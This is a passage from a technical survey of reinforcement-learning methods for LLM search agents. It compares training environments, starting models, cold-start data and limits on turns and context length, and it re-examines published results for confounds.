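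| | DeepDiver | 14.7 | 9.1 | 14.2 | 10.4 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that training on the real web produces richer behaviour than training on Wikipedia. However, they class DeepResearcher as Wikipedia-trained, although only its questions came from Wikipedia-based sets. Like DeepDiver, it searched the live web throughout its training. If the live web were the main cause of the richer behaviour, the two agents should verify and filter about equally often, but DeepDiver does so five to twelve times as often.

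DeepDiver also has more chances to show each behaviour because it sends more queries. On WebPuzzle, all three agents corrected themselves two or three times per hundred queries and resolved conflicts about as often. DeepDiver still leads per query on most of the other sets, but by much less. It stays clearly ahead on all four sets only for verifying and filtering.

That lead probably comes from the cold start. DeepDiver first learned from rollouts by DeepSeek-R1, which was explicitly prompted to cross-check sources, search further when results conflicted, and be willing to abandon early assumptions. These behaviours are therefore not emergent by the standard used here. Shi and colleagues give no counts for the agent after its cold start but before reinforcement learning, so their data can't show what reinforcement learning added.

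The name of the third behaviour is also misleading. GPT-4o's instructions defined it as separating credible information from noisy or irrelevant results and didn't mention checking a fact against a second source. GPT-4o could therefore count ignoring an irrelevant page as an instance of the behaviour, even if the agent hadn't verified anything.

How often the behaviours appeared depended more on the agent than on the questions. All four columns come from tests with the same live English search engine. DeepResearcher showed each behaviour most often on WebPuzzle, which supports Shi and colleagues' view that WebPuzzle is more demanding. But DeepDiver's count for verifying and filtering was highest on Bamboogle.

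DeepDiver's lead in accuracy over DeepResearcher depends on the grader. On WebPuzzle, DeepDiver scored 21.1% and DeepResearcher 5.5% under Shi and colleagues' own grader, but the scores were 16.0% and 15.5% under the grader from R1-Searcher.

### ZeroSearch: a language model as the search engine

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, replace the search engine during training with a language model that writes five short documents for each query. To prepare this simulator, they had a model answer questions using a real search engine and asked a language model whether each retrieved document could answer its query. They fine-tuned the simulator on these labelled examples. Changing "useful" to "noisy" in its prompt makes it write documents that don't help. The prompt also includes the original question and the reference answer, in case the simulator doesn't know the relevant facts.

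Noisy results become more common as training goes on. At step i of m, the probability of getting them is

pᵢ = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities. For the 7B agents the probability goes from 0 to 0.75. Most of the increase comes late, so halfway through training it is still only 0.25.

Sun and colleagues estimate that 64,000 searches would cost $18 to $71 in computing with a simulator, compared with $587 through a commercial service for Google results. Their estimate assumes one search per rollout, so an agent that searches more would cost more. Prices also vary widely between services. Zhang and colleagues put 720,000 calls at a little over $500, less than a tenth of the price per call in Sun and colleagues' estimate for the commercial service.

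Sun and colleagues trained versions of the same 3B base model with either Google or one of several simulated search engines, then tested every version on Google.

| Source of results during training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8% |
| 3B simulator, prompted only | 29.4% |
| 3B simulator, fine-tuned | 30.5% |
| 14B simulator, prompted only | 31.5% |
| 7B simulator, fine-tuned | 33.5% |
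| 14B simulator, fine-tuned | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |

Training with even the crudest simulator produced 86% of the improvement that training with Google did. Much of what the agent learned must therefore be skills that don't require realistic search results, such as calling the tool correctly and picking a short answer out of a passage.

The best simulator beat Google by 1.7 points, but only the simulated runs used a schedule that gradually increased the noise. When Sun and colleagues fixed the noise at 50% instead, the agent scored 32.6%, about the same as with Google. They attribute the schedule's better result to the gradual increase in difficulty. But the schedule for this model rises only to 25% and averages about 10%, so the fixed version had roughly five times as much noise. A fairer test of the schedule would fix the noise at 10%.

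They also logged the number of turns while training a 3B Llama model. It dropped sharply as the model learned the format, then rose and levelled off. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to better searching. Worsening search results may also have contributed, because the four-engine experiment suggests that an agent searches more when each search finds less.

### Offline copies and invented worlds

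Several projects from 2026 keep a real retriever but control the documents it searches. Zhang and colleagues' SearchGym is an invented world of about 3,600 people, organizations and other entities, each with an encyclopedia-style article that a language model wrote. The agent can search for and open these articles. Because the world is fictional, the agent can't answer from memory.

To make sure every question has a findable answer, they generated 15 queries for each link between two articles and kept the link only if at least five queries retrieved the target article. The 41,000 training questions follow chains of the remaining links.

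Zhang and colleagues built this world because they think agents learn the wrong behavior when questions don't match a static corpus. For example, if a question's reference answer is out of date but the corpus contains the current one, an agent that reads the corpus correctly scores 0, while one that guesses the old answer scores 1. The researchers blame such rewards for unstable training and collapse.

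SearchGym's 7B base agent averaged 58.6% on the seven usual test sets, above both versions of ASearcher and the best version of Search-R1, which scored 52.6%. The instruction-tuned version of the same SearchGym model reached only 46.5%. The base agent's result shows that an agent can learn to search in an invented world and use the skill on real articles. How much the clean rewards contributed is unclear, because SearchGym also changes the questions and presents them in order of difficulty.

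Li and colleagues tuned WebSailor-V2's training method on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which they call a "wind tunnel". They then trained the final agent on the live web, using stored results, retries and backup sources to hide most failures. Reinforcement learning raised their 30B agent's BrowseComp score from 24.4% to 35.3%. They report that rewards followed similar trends in both environments and credit the two-stage approach with keeping training stable. But they don't show a run that skipped the offline stage, so something else may explain the stability.

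*REDSearcher* (2026) describes a much larger offline collection, with tens of millions of documents. It combines Wikipedia with search results and web pages saved while the researchers were writing their questions. They deliberately included distracting material and gave the search tool the same interface as a real search service. A collection like this can preserve much of the web's clutter while avoiding the changing results and failed requests of live search.

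### What a simulator's mistakes could teach

Language models make mistakes when they write search results. For a query about second place in the 2018 Tour de France, the ZeroSearch simulator produced a "useful" document that correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, the winner, third. The agent would still have earned its reward, since the question was only about second place.

None of these studies measures what agents learn from such errors, but ZeroSearch's design suggests some likely effects. In the examples that Sun and colleagues examined, useful documents always contained the right answer, while noisy ones left it out. An agent trained this way probably learns to search again when its results don't help, but it has little reason to doubt a passage that states an answer, a weakness that planted echoes exploit.

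The simulator may also reward careless queries. Its prompt contains the original question and the final answer, so it can supply that answer even if a real engine wouldn't have returned it for the agent's query. This could discourage an agent from breaking a multi-hop question into steps, but the scores show no consistent sign of this effect. The 3B base agent trained with ZeroSearch beat its Google-trained counterpart on all four multi-hop sets, while the 7B base agent did better on two and worse on two.

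An agent trained with ZeroSearch also gets no practice in admitting that evidence is missing. Even at the highest noise level, where four searches in a row would all return noisy results about 32% of the time, another search could still produce the answer. SearchGym is designed so that evidence is never missing.

*DeepStress* (2026) tests agents with documents written by a language model, and cautions that these may be cleaner and less varied than real search results. Each search returns only one document, so the test can't show how an agent handles conflicting documents from a single search.

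Checking a simulator with another language model can hide errors that both models make. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully language models simulate environments, avoids this by using answers that a program has verified. Simulated users present a related problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and finds that the simulated users are more cooperative and more similar to one another. It concludes that success with a simulated user shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. The same caution seems reasonable for simulated search engines, though Sun and colleagues tested their agents on Google.

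### Choosing an environment

The table compares the usual form of each environment.

| | Fixed corpus | Live web | Language model as search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No fee per search | Usually the highest, with a fee per search | Computing time for the simulator |
| Reproducibility | Exact, with the same index | Poor, because pages and rankings change | Good only with the same simulator and settings |
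| Noise | Mostly irrelevant passages | Irrelevant or conflicting pages and failed requests | Set by the designer |
| Missing information | Fixed gaps that researchers can look for | Gaps that nobody can fully check | Rare, because the prompt supplies the answer |
| Leaked answers | The model may remember the corpus | The model may remember the answer, or a page may reprint the test | The simulator has the answer in its prompt |

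No environment is best in every respect. A fixed corpus suits experiments on abstention because researchers can delete evidence and confirm that it is gone, but the usual Wikipedia copy already lacks some of the documents needed to answer the questions. An invented world like SearchGym keeps the low cost and exact repeatability of a fixed corpus while preventing the agent from relying on memorized facts. The live web is the most realistic, but researchers can't easily tell whether a failure came from the agent or from the web.

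The four-engine experiment gives the clearest controlled evidence that the environment changes an agent's behaviour, specifically how much it searches. Sun and colleagues' comparison with Google also keeps the model, questions and test engine the same, but apart from the noise schedule, it mainly compares scores rather than search habits.

There is no comparable evidence that training on the live web teaches agents to cross-check sources or admit that evidence is missing. To test this, researchers could retrain DeepResearcher on a copy of Wikipedia, keeping the same questions, reading agent and limits. They could then give both versions the same search engine, plant false claims or delete evidence, and count how often each version cross-checks sources or admits that evidence is missing.

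## How the starting model shapes what is learned

Two agents trained in the same environment with the same reward can learn different things if they start from different models, because training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model's early habits are a precondition for learning.

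Searching makes this harder because it takes several steps, and the chances of getting each one right multiply. Suppose a model has a 20% chance each of writing a valid search call, choosing a useful query and picking the right answer out of the results. It succeeds by searching in 0.8% of rollouts, so only 4% of groups of five contain such a success to learn from. If each chance were 60%, it would succeed by searching in 22% of rollouts, and 70% of groups would contain a success.

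### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions, which should help it obey a prompt that explains how to search. In the Search-R1 experiments, Jin and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models started with higher rewards and improved faster, but the base models caught up and finished training with very similar rewards.

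Test scores differed more. The table gives the average exact match of Qwen2.5 models on the seven usual question sets. It includes results from a follow-up study in which Jin and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting.

| Size and algorithm | Base, exact match only | Tuned, exact match only | Base, with format reward | Tuned, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.389 | 0.334 |
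| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.336 | 0.382 | 0.319 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.370 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.378 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.433 | 0.459 | 0.456 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.446 | 0.491 | 0.471 |

With exact match as the only reward, each type of model wins three of the six comparisons. With the format reward, the base model wins all six, although one margin is only 0.003. The smaller base models apparently struggled mainly because they couldn't search in the required format, and a small reward was enough to teach them to do so.

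### The format of a search call

The base models may lead partly because Search-R1's query format puts the tuned models at a disadvantage. Search-R1 has the model write its query between two custom markers, but Qwen's tuned models had already learned the Hermes format, in which tool calls are written in JSON. Zhao and colleagues trained agents with both formats. The table shows their results with the plain outcome reward.

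| Starting model | Search-R1 markers | Hermes format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 45.5% | Training failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 49.5% |

With the Search-R1 markers, the base model outperforms both tuned models, including the newer Qwen3-8B. When the tuned 7B model can use the format it has already learned, it matches the base model.

The familiar format gave the higher score in six of the eight comparisons across the four training methods and two tuned models. In one exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with IGPO, which rewards information gain, scored 38.1% with the Search-R1 markers and 33.8% with the familiar format.

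Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of introducing the Hermes format to the base model, but it didn't produce valid JSON reliably enough for training to work. A model that can't make a valid call gets no feedback on the quality of its query. Comparing a base model with a tuned one in a single format therefore partly measures which model the format suits.

### Models specialised in reasoning

In their follow-up, Jin and colleagues tested whether a model trained for long reasoning makes a better search agent. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that had learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

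| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.434 | 0.420 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.344 | 0.100 |

The reasoning model seldom searched early in training, so it had few rollouts from which to learn that searching helps. Under PPO it slowly learned to search, but under GRPO its training collapsed. Jin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to poor instruction following, which kept the model from learning the format of a search call. DeepSeek also built this model on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so it may have had less factual knowledge to begin with.

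A reasoning model can do very well once it has seen examples. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to search the live web and open pages. The best agent started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. After a cold start (training on examples) and reinforcement learning, it answered 51.5% of the questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, compared with 40.7% for an agent that started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B.

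Without the cold start, reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B produced an agent that found the right answer at least once in three attempts on only 5% of GAIA questions. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a cold start is essential for such tasks. But the same model had scored 37.8% in a single attempt when they only prompted it to search, so it didn't lack the ability. Either the training run damaged the model or the run used a format it couldn't handle.

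### From 3 to 32 billion parameters

Larger models make better search agents, but how much better is uncertain. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO and a format reward, and tested them on Bamboogle. Scores rose with each increase in size, but by smaller amounts. The researchers suggest that searching depends less on knowledge stored in the model than on finding information outside it.

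The evidence for diminishing returns is weak because Bamboogle has only 125 questions. In the format-reward experiment, the GRPO-trained base models scored 0.307, 0.411 and 0.516 on Bamboogle at 3B, 7B and 14B, so gains did not slow up to 14B. Passages missing from the Wikipedia corpus could also limit the largest models' scores, since no agent can retrieve them.

The original Search-R1 paper concluded that larger models are better at learning to search, because its 7B agent improved on retrieval-augmented generation by 41% and its 3B agent by only 20%. The format reward removes most of that difference, because the smaller model's main problem was getting started. With this reward, the 3B base agent reaches 0.389, 44% above the 0.270 that retrieval-augmented generation achieves at that size, and the corresponding improvement for the 7B base agent is 43%.

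### Below one billion parameters

The smallest models have the most difficulty getting started. In *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Before training, it scored 0.006 on the seven usual test sets.

The model could read better than that score suggests. Given the right passage and told to answer immediately, it got 38.6% of Natural Questions items right, but only 3.4% when it was allowed to reason first. On MuSiQue it made 3.86 searches per question, more than any of the trained agents, but its searches rarely found the answer.

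GRPO training collapsed early, so Kotoge and colleagues used PPO and added a teacher, a 3B Search-R1 agent. Their method, DGPO, first trains the student model on the teacher's correct rollouts, including the probabilities the teacher gave to alternative words, a stage called a cold start. During reinforcement learning, the student gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one. The penalty grows with the distance between the student's word probabilities and the teacher's, so the student imitates the teacher only when its own answer is wrong.

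| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| PPO alone | 0.238 | 0.250 |
| Imitating the teacher only | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| DGPO | 0.329 | 0.389 |
| The teacher itself | 0.353 | 0.438 |

The teacher helped both model families, but PPO alone also raised scores substantially. The student trained with PPO alone wrote slightly better first queries than the 3B agent used as the teacher. On Natural Questions, its first search returned a passage containing the answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the 3B agent. It did worse than the DGPO student on multi-step questions, scoring 0.073 on Bamboogle compared with 0.274. The DGPO student also searched more often on MuSiQue, averaging 2.64 searches per question compared with 1.68 for the PPO-only student. The teacher seems to have helped mainly by teaching the student to continue after the first search.

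Jayadas and colleagues later showed that a model this small can do well without a teacher during training. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with plain GRPO in nine runs, which covered the three rewards compared earlier. The best run raised the model's score from 0.092 to 0.352 and was still improving when it ended. They trained on MuSiQue alone, so six of the seven test sets were new to the agent.

Their model had several advantages over Kotoge and colleagues' student. It was larger and from a newer generation, and it used the tool-call format it had learned in earlier training. The researchers had also tuned the prompt before training began, which served part of the purpose that a cold start serves elsewhere. Replacing a long default prompt with a short one multiplied the untrained model's score by 6.6, and choosing the best of 12 wordings multiplied it by about 1.7 again. Without these prompt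 changes, the model would have started at about 0.008, almost as low as the half-billion-parameter Qwen.

Jayadas and colleagues note that no primary source documents how the small Qwen3.5 models were made, so their model may have learned from a larger teacher model before this training began. Their result shows that a well-prepared model with fewer than one billion parameters can learn to search through plain reinforcement learning, but they tested only one such model.

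### What example rollouts add

A cold start trains the model on examples that show how to call the tool, when to search again and how to finish. This makes every step more likely, so when reinforcement learning begins, many groups of attempts contain both successes and failures.

For WebDancer, Wu and colleagues collected example rollouts with short reasoning from GPT-4o and with long reasoning from QwQ-Plus, a reasoning model. They kept only rollouts that had a valid format and a correct answer and passed a check for repetition and faulty logic. The table shows how often agents trained on each kind of rollout got a GAIA question right at least once in three attempts, and how often their output was invalid.

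| Starting model | Right, short examples | Right, long examples | Invalid, short examples | Invalid, long examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 35.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.7% | 45.6% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.7% | 58.3% | 1.0% | 13.3% |

How much a model gains from an example depends on what it could already do. The long examples raised the reasoning model's score by almost 14 points and the other two models' scores by two or three. They also made all three models produce more invalid output, often because the models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

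Reinforcement learning after the cold start helped the general-purpose models most. They then answered about as many questions correctly in one attempt as they previously had in three. One would expect this if training makes occasional successes more reliable. But their three-attempt scores also rose, so they solved some questions that they had previously failed in all three attempts. QwQ-32B improved only slightly, although its answers became more consistent. Wu and colleagues suggest that its very long rollouts made useful rewards too rare.

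Shi and colleagues gave DeepDiver a more varied cold start, using about 5,500 examples with responses from DeepSeek-R1. Of these, 2,000 were questions from their own WebPuzzle set and 2,200 were general reasoning problems. The rest came from real users' queries, most supplied with retrieved documents.

These examples nearly erased the difference in how much the two starting models searched. They also produced more than half of each model's total accuracy gain, and reinforcement learning produced the rest.

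Habits copied from example rollouts aren't emergent by the standard used here. Supervised training directly raises the probability of each step in the examples, whether or not it helped find the answer. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen or weaken these habits.

The cold start can still be necessary. In EchoSpec, for example, reinforcement learning did nothing to make agents search past false claims until they had seen examples of that behavior.

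### Where the habit of checking comes from

The best evidence that checking depends on the starting model comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on it in the same way. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

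Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama examples of these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before reinforcement learning, and Llama improved as much as Qwen. The improvement came from the habits, not from correct answers or extra length. Examples with wrong solutions worked just as well if they showed the habits, while examples of equal length filled with placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30–35%.

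A habit that one model lacks may still appear in others from the same family. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives three examples in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checks or corrects itself after PPO training without any example rollouts. The paper presents these as strong evidence that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, but three selected examples don't show how often the model did this before training.

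Jin, Paladugu and Xiong ran a similar experiment with search agents. They selected example rollouts from Gemini 2.5 Flash that showed four habits: verifying information, evaluating the authority of sources, recovering from errors, and changing strategy in response to the results. The table gives accuracy after reinforcement learning, averaged over three sets of web questions.

| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
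|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Random selection | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| Right answers only | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| All four habits | 22.1% | 19.9% |

(The paper prints 13.3% as Llama's average with right-answer examples, but the three scores it lists average 17.4%.)

Here too, it hardly mattered whether the answers in the examples were right. Qwen scored 23.5% after examples that showed all four habits but ended in wrong answers, and 23.6% after examples that ended in right ones. Both are higher than the 22.1% it scored after a mixture of the two, so differences of a point or two between these runs may be due to chance.

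The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the habits as well as the Countdown study does, because the selected rollouts were also longer. They averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 4.6 for the random selection and 3.9 for the right-answer examples. Their length may have helped by teaching the agent to keep searching, and the experiment had no control with rollouts of equal length. Better formatting is a less likely explanation, because the agent trained without examples mastered the format within 20 training steps.

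Reinforcement learning can weaken habits a model already has. When Llama had already learned all four of the Countdown habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. In Jin, Paladugu and Xiong's search agent trained without examples, checking also became slightly rarer. Checking is more useful in Countdown, where a quick calculation shows whether a solution is wrong and the model can try another. A search agent has to run another search to check its answer, and the result seldom changes that answer.

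## Limits on turns and context length

Search agents train under limits on turns and tokens. The token limit usually covers retrieved passages as well as the agent's own text. An unfinished rollout normally scores zero, so both limits affect what the agent learns.

### The token cap as a hidden penalty on length

A limit on turns or context length can teach an agent to search less even when the reward has no term for length. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a question, scored by token F1. Two finish after two searches with half-right answers and score 0.5 each. The other three are still searching when they reach the limit, so they score 0. GRPO gives the finished rollouts an advantage of +1.22 and the unfinished ones −0.82. Training therefore makes the queries in the unfinished rollouts less likely, including any that were finding useful evidence.

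Jayadas and colleagues think this happened to their 0.8-billion-parameter model, which was limited to 8,192 tokens and ten turns. Each search used roughly 1,000 tokens, so the token limit allowed about eight searches and usually ended a rollout before the turn limit did. The table shows the first and last steps of their longest run with each reward.

| | F1 | F1 with format floor | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
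| Tool calls per question | 6.6 → 3.4 | 6.5 → 4.3 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| Tokens per rollout | 6,435 → 3,694 | 6,360 → 4,730 | 6,380 → 6,031 |
| Rollouts that hit the cap | 63% → 1% | 63% → 1% | 62% → 36% |
| Rollouts without a valid answer | 72% → 1% | 72% → 1% | 72% → 37% |

The exact-match agent shortened its rollouts too, but later lengthened them again, perhaps because its reward gave it less reason to finish.

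In all nine training runs, the share of rollouts that hit the cap correlated with the share without a valid answer at 0.98 to 0.99. This shows that the cap accounts for most of the missing answers, since a rollout that hits the cap can't answer. It doesn't show that the cap made the agent search less, which Jayadas and colleagues didn't test. The model may have tended towards short rollouts from the start. Repeating the F1 run with a much higher cap would test this directly.

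The shorter rollouts used less compute but didn't make the agents more accurate. In seven of the nine runs, the checkpoints that made more tool calls tended to score higher.

### Why accuracy peaks at two searches

In the comparison of rewards, agents trained by Jayadas and colleagues did best in rollouts that finished after two searches, and this was true on each of the four multi-hop sets. This pattern does not by itself show that the agents should stop after two searches.

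Agents search more on hard questions, which can make extra searches look harmful even when they help. Suppose an agent is right 50% of the time on easy questions after two searches. On hard questions it would be right only 10% of the time after two searches, so it searches twice more and is right 20% of the time. Grouped by number of searches, its accuracy is 50% at two and 20% at four, even though the extra searches doubled its accuracy on the hard questions. Jayadas and colleagues point out this problem. They also note that accuracy drops steeply at the highest search counts when unfinished rollouts are included, because rollouts that the software cuts off score zero.

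In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind WebSailor-V2) trained a 4B agent and tested it on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which they sorted by difficulty using a separate agent's results. The average number of searches rose from 8.9 on the easy questions to 29.9 on the hard ones, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 13.4%. The extra searches probably didn't cause the lower accuracy, because a simpler agent that made fewer than four searches on average answered only 3.9% of the hard questions correctly.

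A better test varies the number of searches while keeping the questions the same. In Luo's test of a Search-R1 agent, accuracy was still rising slightly at the fourth search. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) set a minimum number of turns for a trained agent on three sets of harder questions. Its average accuracy rose as they raised the minimum.

### From 4 turns to 32

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with four methods under limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, then tested every agent under all four limits. The table compares the smallest and largest training limits.

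| Method | Exact match, 4 turns in training and test | Searches | Exact match, 32 turns in training and test | Searches | Exact match, trained with 32 turns, tested with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5% | 1.72 | 43.3% | 5.40 | 22.1% |
| GiGPO | 47.2% | 1.62 | 42.3% | 1.41 | 42.9% |
| IGPO | 49.1% | 3.00 | 44.9% | 2.16 | 39.6% |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6% | 2.07 | 44.3% | 2.54 | 42.4% |

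With 32 turns, three of the four methods scored about five points lower than with 4. (The paper's text says that the Search-R1 and IGPO agents averaged about 8 searches under the 32-turn limit and the other two about 4. Its detailed results give the lower figures shown here.)

Giving agents more turns in the test than in training hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues report a largest gain of 0.3 points, although their detailed results include one of 0.5. The agents didn't use the extra turns. The IGPO agent trained with four turns averaged 3.00 searches whether the test allowed 4 turns or 32. The answer seems to take up the last turn, since no agent averaged more than three searches under a four-turn limit. This IGPO agent had apparently learned to search as often as its training allowed and then answer.

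Allowing fewer turns at test time than in training can do much more harm. The Search-R1 agent trained with eight turns averaged four searches, and its exact match fell from 44.3% to 21.0% when it was tested with only four turns. The prompt doesn't mention the limit, so the agent had no cue to answer sooner.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly reports that the trained agents' lead over their base models grew as the turn limit rose. Under tight limits the lead shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better, even where the allowed turns left plenty of room for a higher score. The paper suggests that training mainly improves how an agent handles long rollouts, and not necessarily each step. This would fit the replay test, in which three of four trained agents wrote queries with lower recall than the untrained model's.

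Zhao and colleagues blame the lower scores under large training limits on unstable training, and say these question sets almost never require more than eight searches. The search counts support the second point, since three of the four agents averaged fewer than three searches with 32 turns available. The evidence for instability is weaker, because each setting has only one score and the scores are erratic. Search-R1 scored 49.5%, 44.3%, 37.9% and 43.3% when trained and tested with 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns. IGPO's score fell by 4.2 points between 4 and 32 turns, but doubling the batch size alone lowered it by 5.0 points.

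The experiment also appears to have kept the default limit of 4,096 tokens per response. If that limit includes the retrieved passages, many long rollouts would have run out of tokens well before their 32nd turn.

### ASearcher and its 128 turns

Gao and colleagues argue that limits of ten turns or fewer stop agents from learning complex strategies. They trained 7B and 14B versions of ASearcher with a limit of 32 turns, and a version based on the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a limit of 128.

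Training normally collects a batch of rollouts before updating the model, so one very long rollout can leave most of the processors idle. In ASearcher's training, the longest rollouts contained up to a hundred times as many tokens as the shortest. Gao and colleagues therefore used asynchronous training, which updates the model as soon as enough rollouts have finished, while the long ones continue in the background. This saves time, but a long rollout may then span several versions of the model, so the longest rollouts provide the most outdated training data. Zhao and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B that such data can do harm.

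The smaller agents increased their searches to about six per question. The QwQ agent's longest rollouts reached around 40 tool calls by step 200, with occasional peaks of 70, and some contained more than 150,000 generated tokens. Training raised the QwQ agent's accuracy by 9.1 points on GAIA, to 52.8%, and by 12.0 points on FRAMES, to 70.9%.

Harder questions also contributed to the long rollouts. Gao and colleagues kept 16,000 of 304,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. An already trained agent had answered each of these 16,000 correctly in at least one but fewer than half of 16 attempts, and had needed more than one search to do so. The researchers also created about 25,600 synthetic questions by inserting extra facts and making details vaguer. For example, "When was Michael P. Hein born?" became a question that describes him, without naming him, as a county executive who let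 "a historic mountain railway" keep operating.

The smaller agents' six searches are close to the 5.4 that Zhao and colleagues' Search-R1 agent averaged with the same limit of 32 turns, and both figures are far below that limit. The QwQ agent searched for much longer, but it also had a stronger starting model and access to the live web, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from allowing 128 turns.

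### Making room for more searches

Some agents from 2026 search for longer still. *QUEST* (2026) allows up to 100 turns with tool calls, and rollouts in *REDSearcher* often reach 128,000 tokens. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes rollouts with hundreds of tool calls. Tool results made up most of the context at the end of BrowseComp-Plus rollouts by models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026).

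The simplest remedy is to show the model only recent material. ASearcher's QwQ agent sees the last 25,000 characters of a condensed history. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) keeps all the agent's reasoning and queries but replaces every tool result except the latest five with a short marker. The agent can then use facts from an older result only if it recorded them in its reasoning. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) uses a sliding window both when generating example rollouts and during reinforcement learning, so the agent trains under the conditions it will face in use.

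In LexiHorizon, expanding the context from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the share of rollouts with a valid answer from 67.0% to 99.9%. But the reward still stayed flat during training until Nong and colleagues also removed old tool results, so the context limit was only part of the problem. The reward includes a bonus for each of the first 30 tool calls if the answer earns any credit, so any growth in the agent's tool use would not be emergent.

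Another approach is to summarise the history. In Glasseek, when the context passes a set length, the same model writes a summary in a separate call, and the agent continues from it. *Traverse* (2026) lets the agent decide when to summarise and start afresh. After every tool call, the software tells the agent how many tokens it has used, so it can tell how close it is to the limit. *LongSeeker* (2026) gives the agent finer control by letting it compress or delete parts of the history, keep excerpts and roll back to an earlier point. Its agent learned these operations from 10,000 synthetic example rollouts.

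TreeFlex stores the agent's progress as a tree of saved states, each with a short summary. The model reads all the summaries, chooses a state to resume and writes an instruction for the next stage. It then continues with only the summaries on the path to that state in its context. It can leave a dead end without keeping its useless pages, and return to it if later evidence makes it look promising.

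### Training on a history that changes

Managing the context complicates reinforcement learning because a rollout is no longer one continuous text. The update compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated it. This comparison is valid only if both probabilities are based on the same preceding text. Pang and colleagues therefore split a rollout wherever the context changed and train on each segment with the context the model had when generating it. Li and colleagues do the same for each stretch of work in TreeFlex.

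A split rollout still has only one final answer to score, so every segment receives the same outcome-based advantage. Splitting can also give a rollout too much weight. If the algorithm averages the loss within each segment and then adds the averages, a rollout with four segments counts four times as much as a rollout with one. If long rollouts fail more often, this extra weight would also discourage long searches more strongly.

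Pang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each segment's advantage by its share of the tokens the model wrote in the rollout. Segments of 600, 300 and 100 tokens get factors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so together they count as one rollout. It is unclear how much this correction matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained one agent with each of three ways of weighting segments in TreeFlex, and the agents scored within 2.1 points of each other on BrowseComp-Plus.

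The systems also differ in whether they train the model on its own summaries. Pang and colleagues exclude the summaries from the loss, so the agent doesn't learn directly from the reward to write better ones. Li and colleagues train the model on the summaries it writes, and Gao and colleagues train it on its summaries of web pages. In both of these systems, a right answer also reinforces the summaries that preceded it.

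### Other ways to treat unfinished rollouts

Some projects don't simply score an unfinished rollout as a failure. In *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), when no more than 4,096 of the 32,768 context tokens remain, the software disables the tools and prompts the agent for a final answer. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) and *VSearcher* (2026) leave cut-off rollouts out of the loss but still use their scores to calculate the other rollouts' advantages.

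Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the loss weakens the hidden penalty on long rollouts without removing it. The update no longer makes the queries in unfinished rollouts less likely, but their low scores still reduce the group's average. This raises the advantage of the rollouts that finished, which are likely to be shorter.

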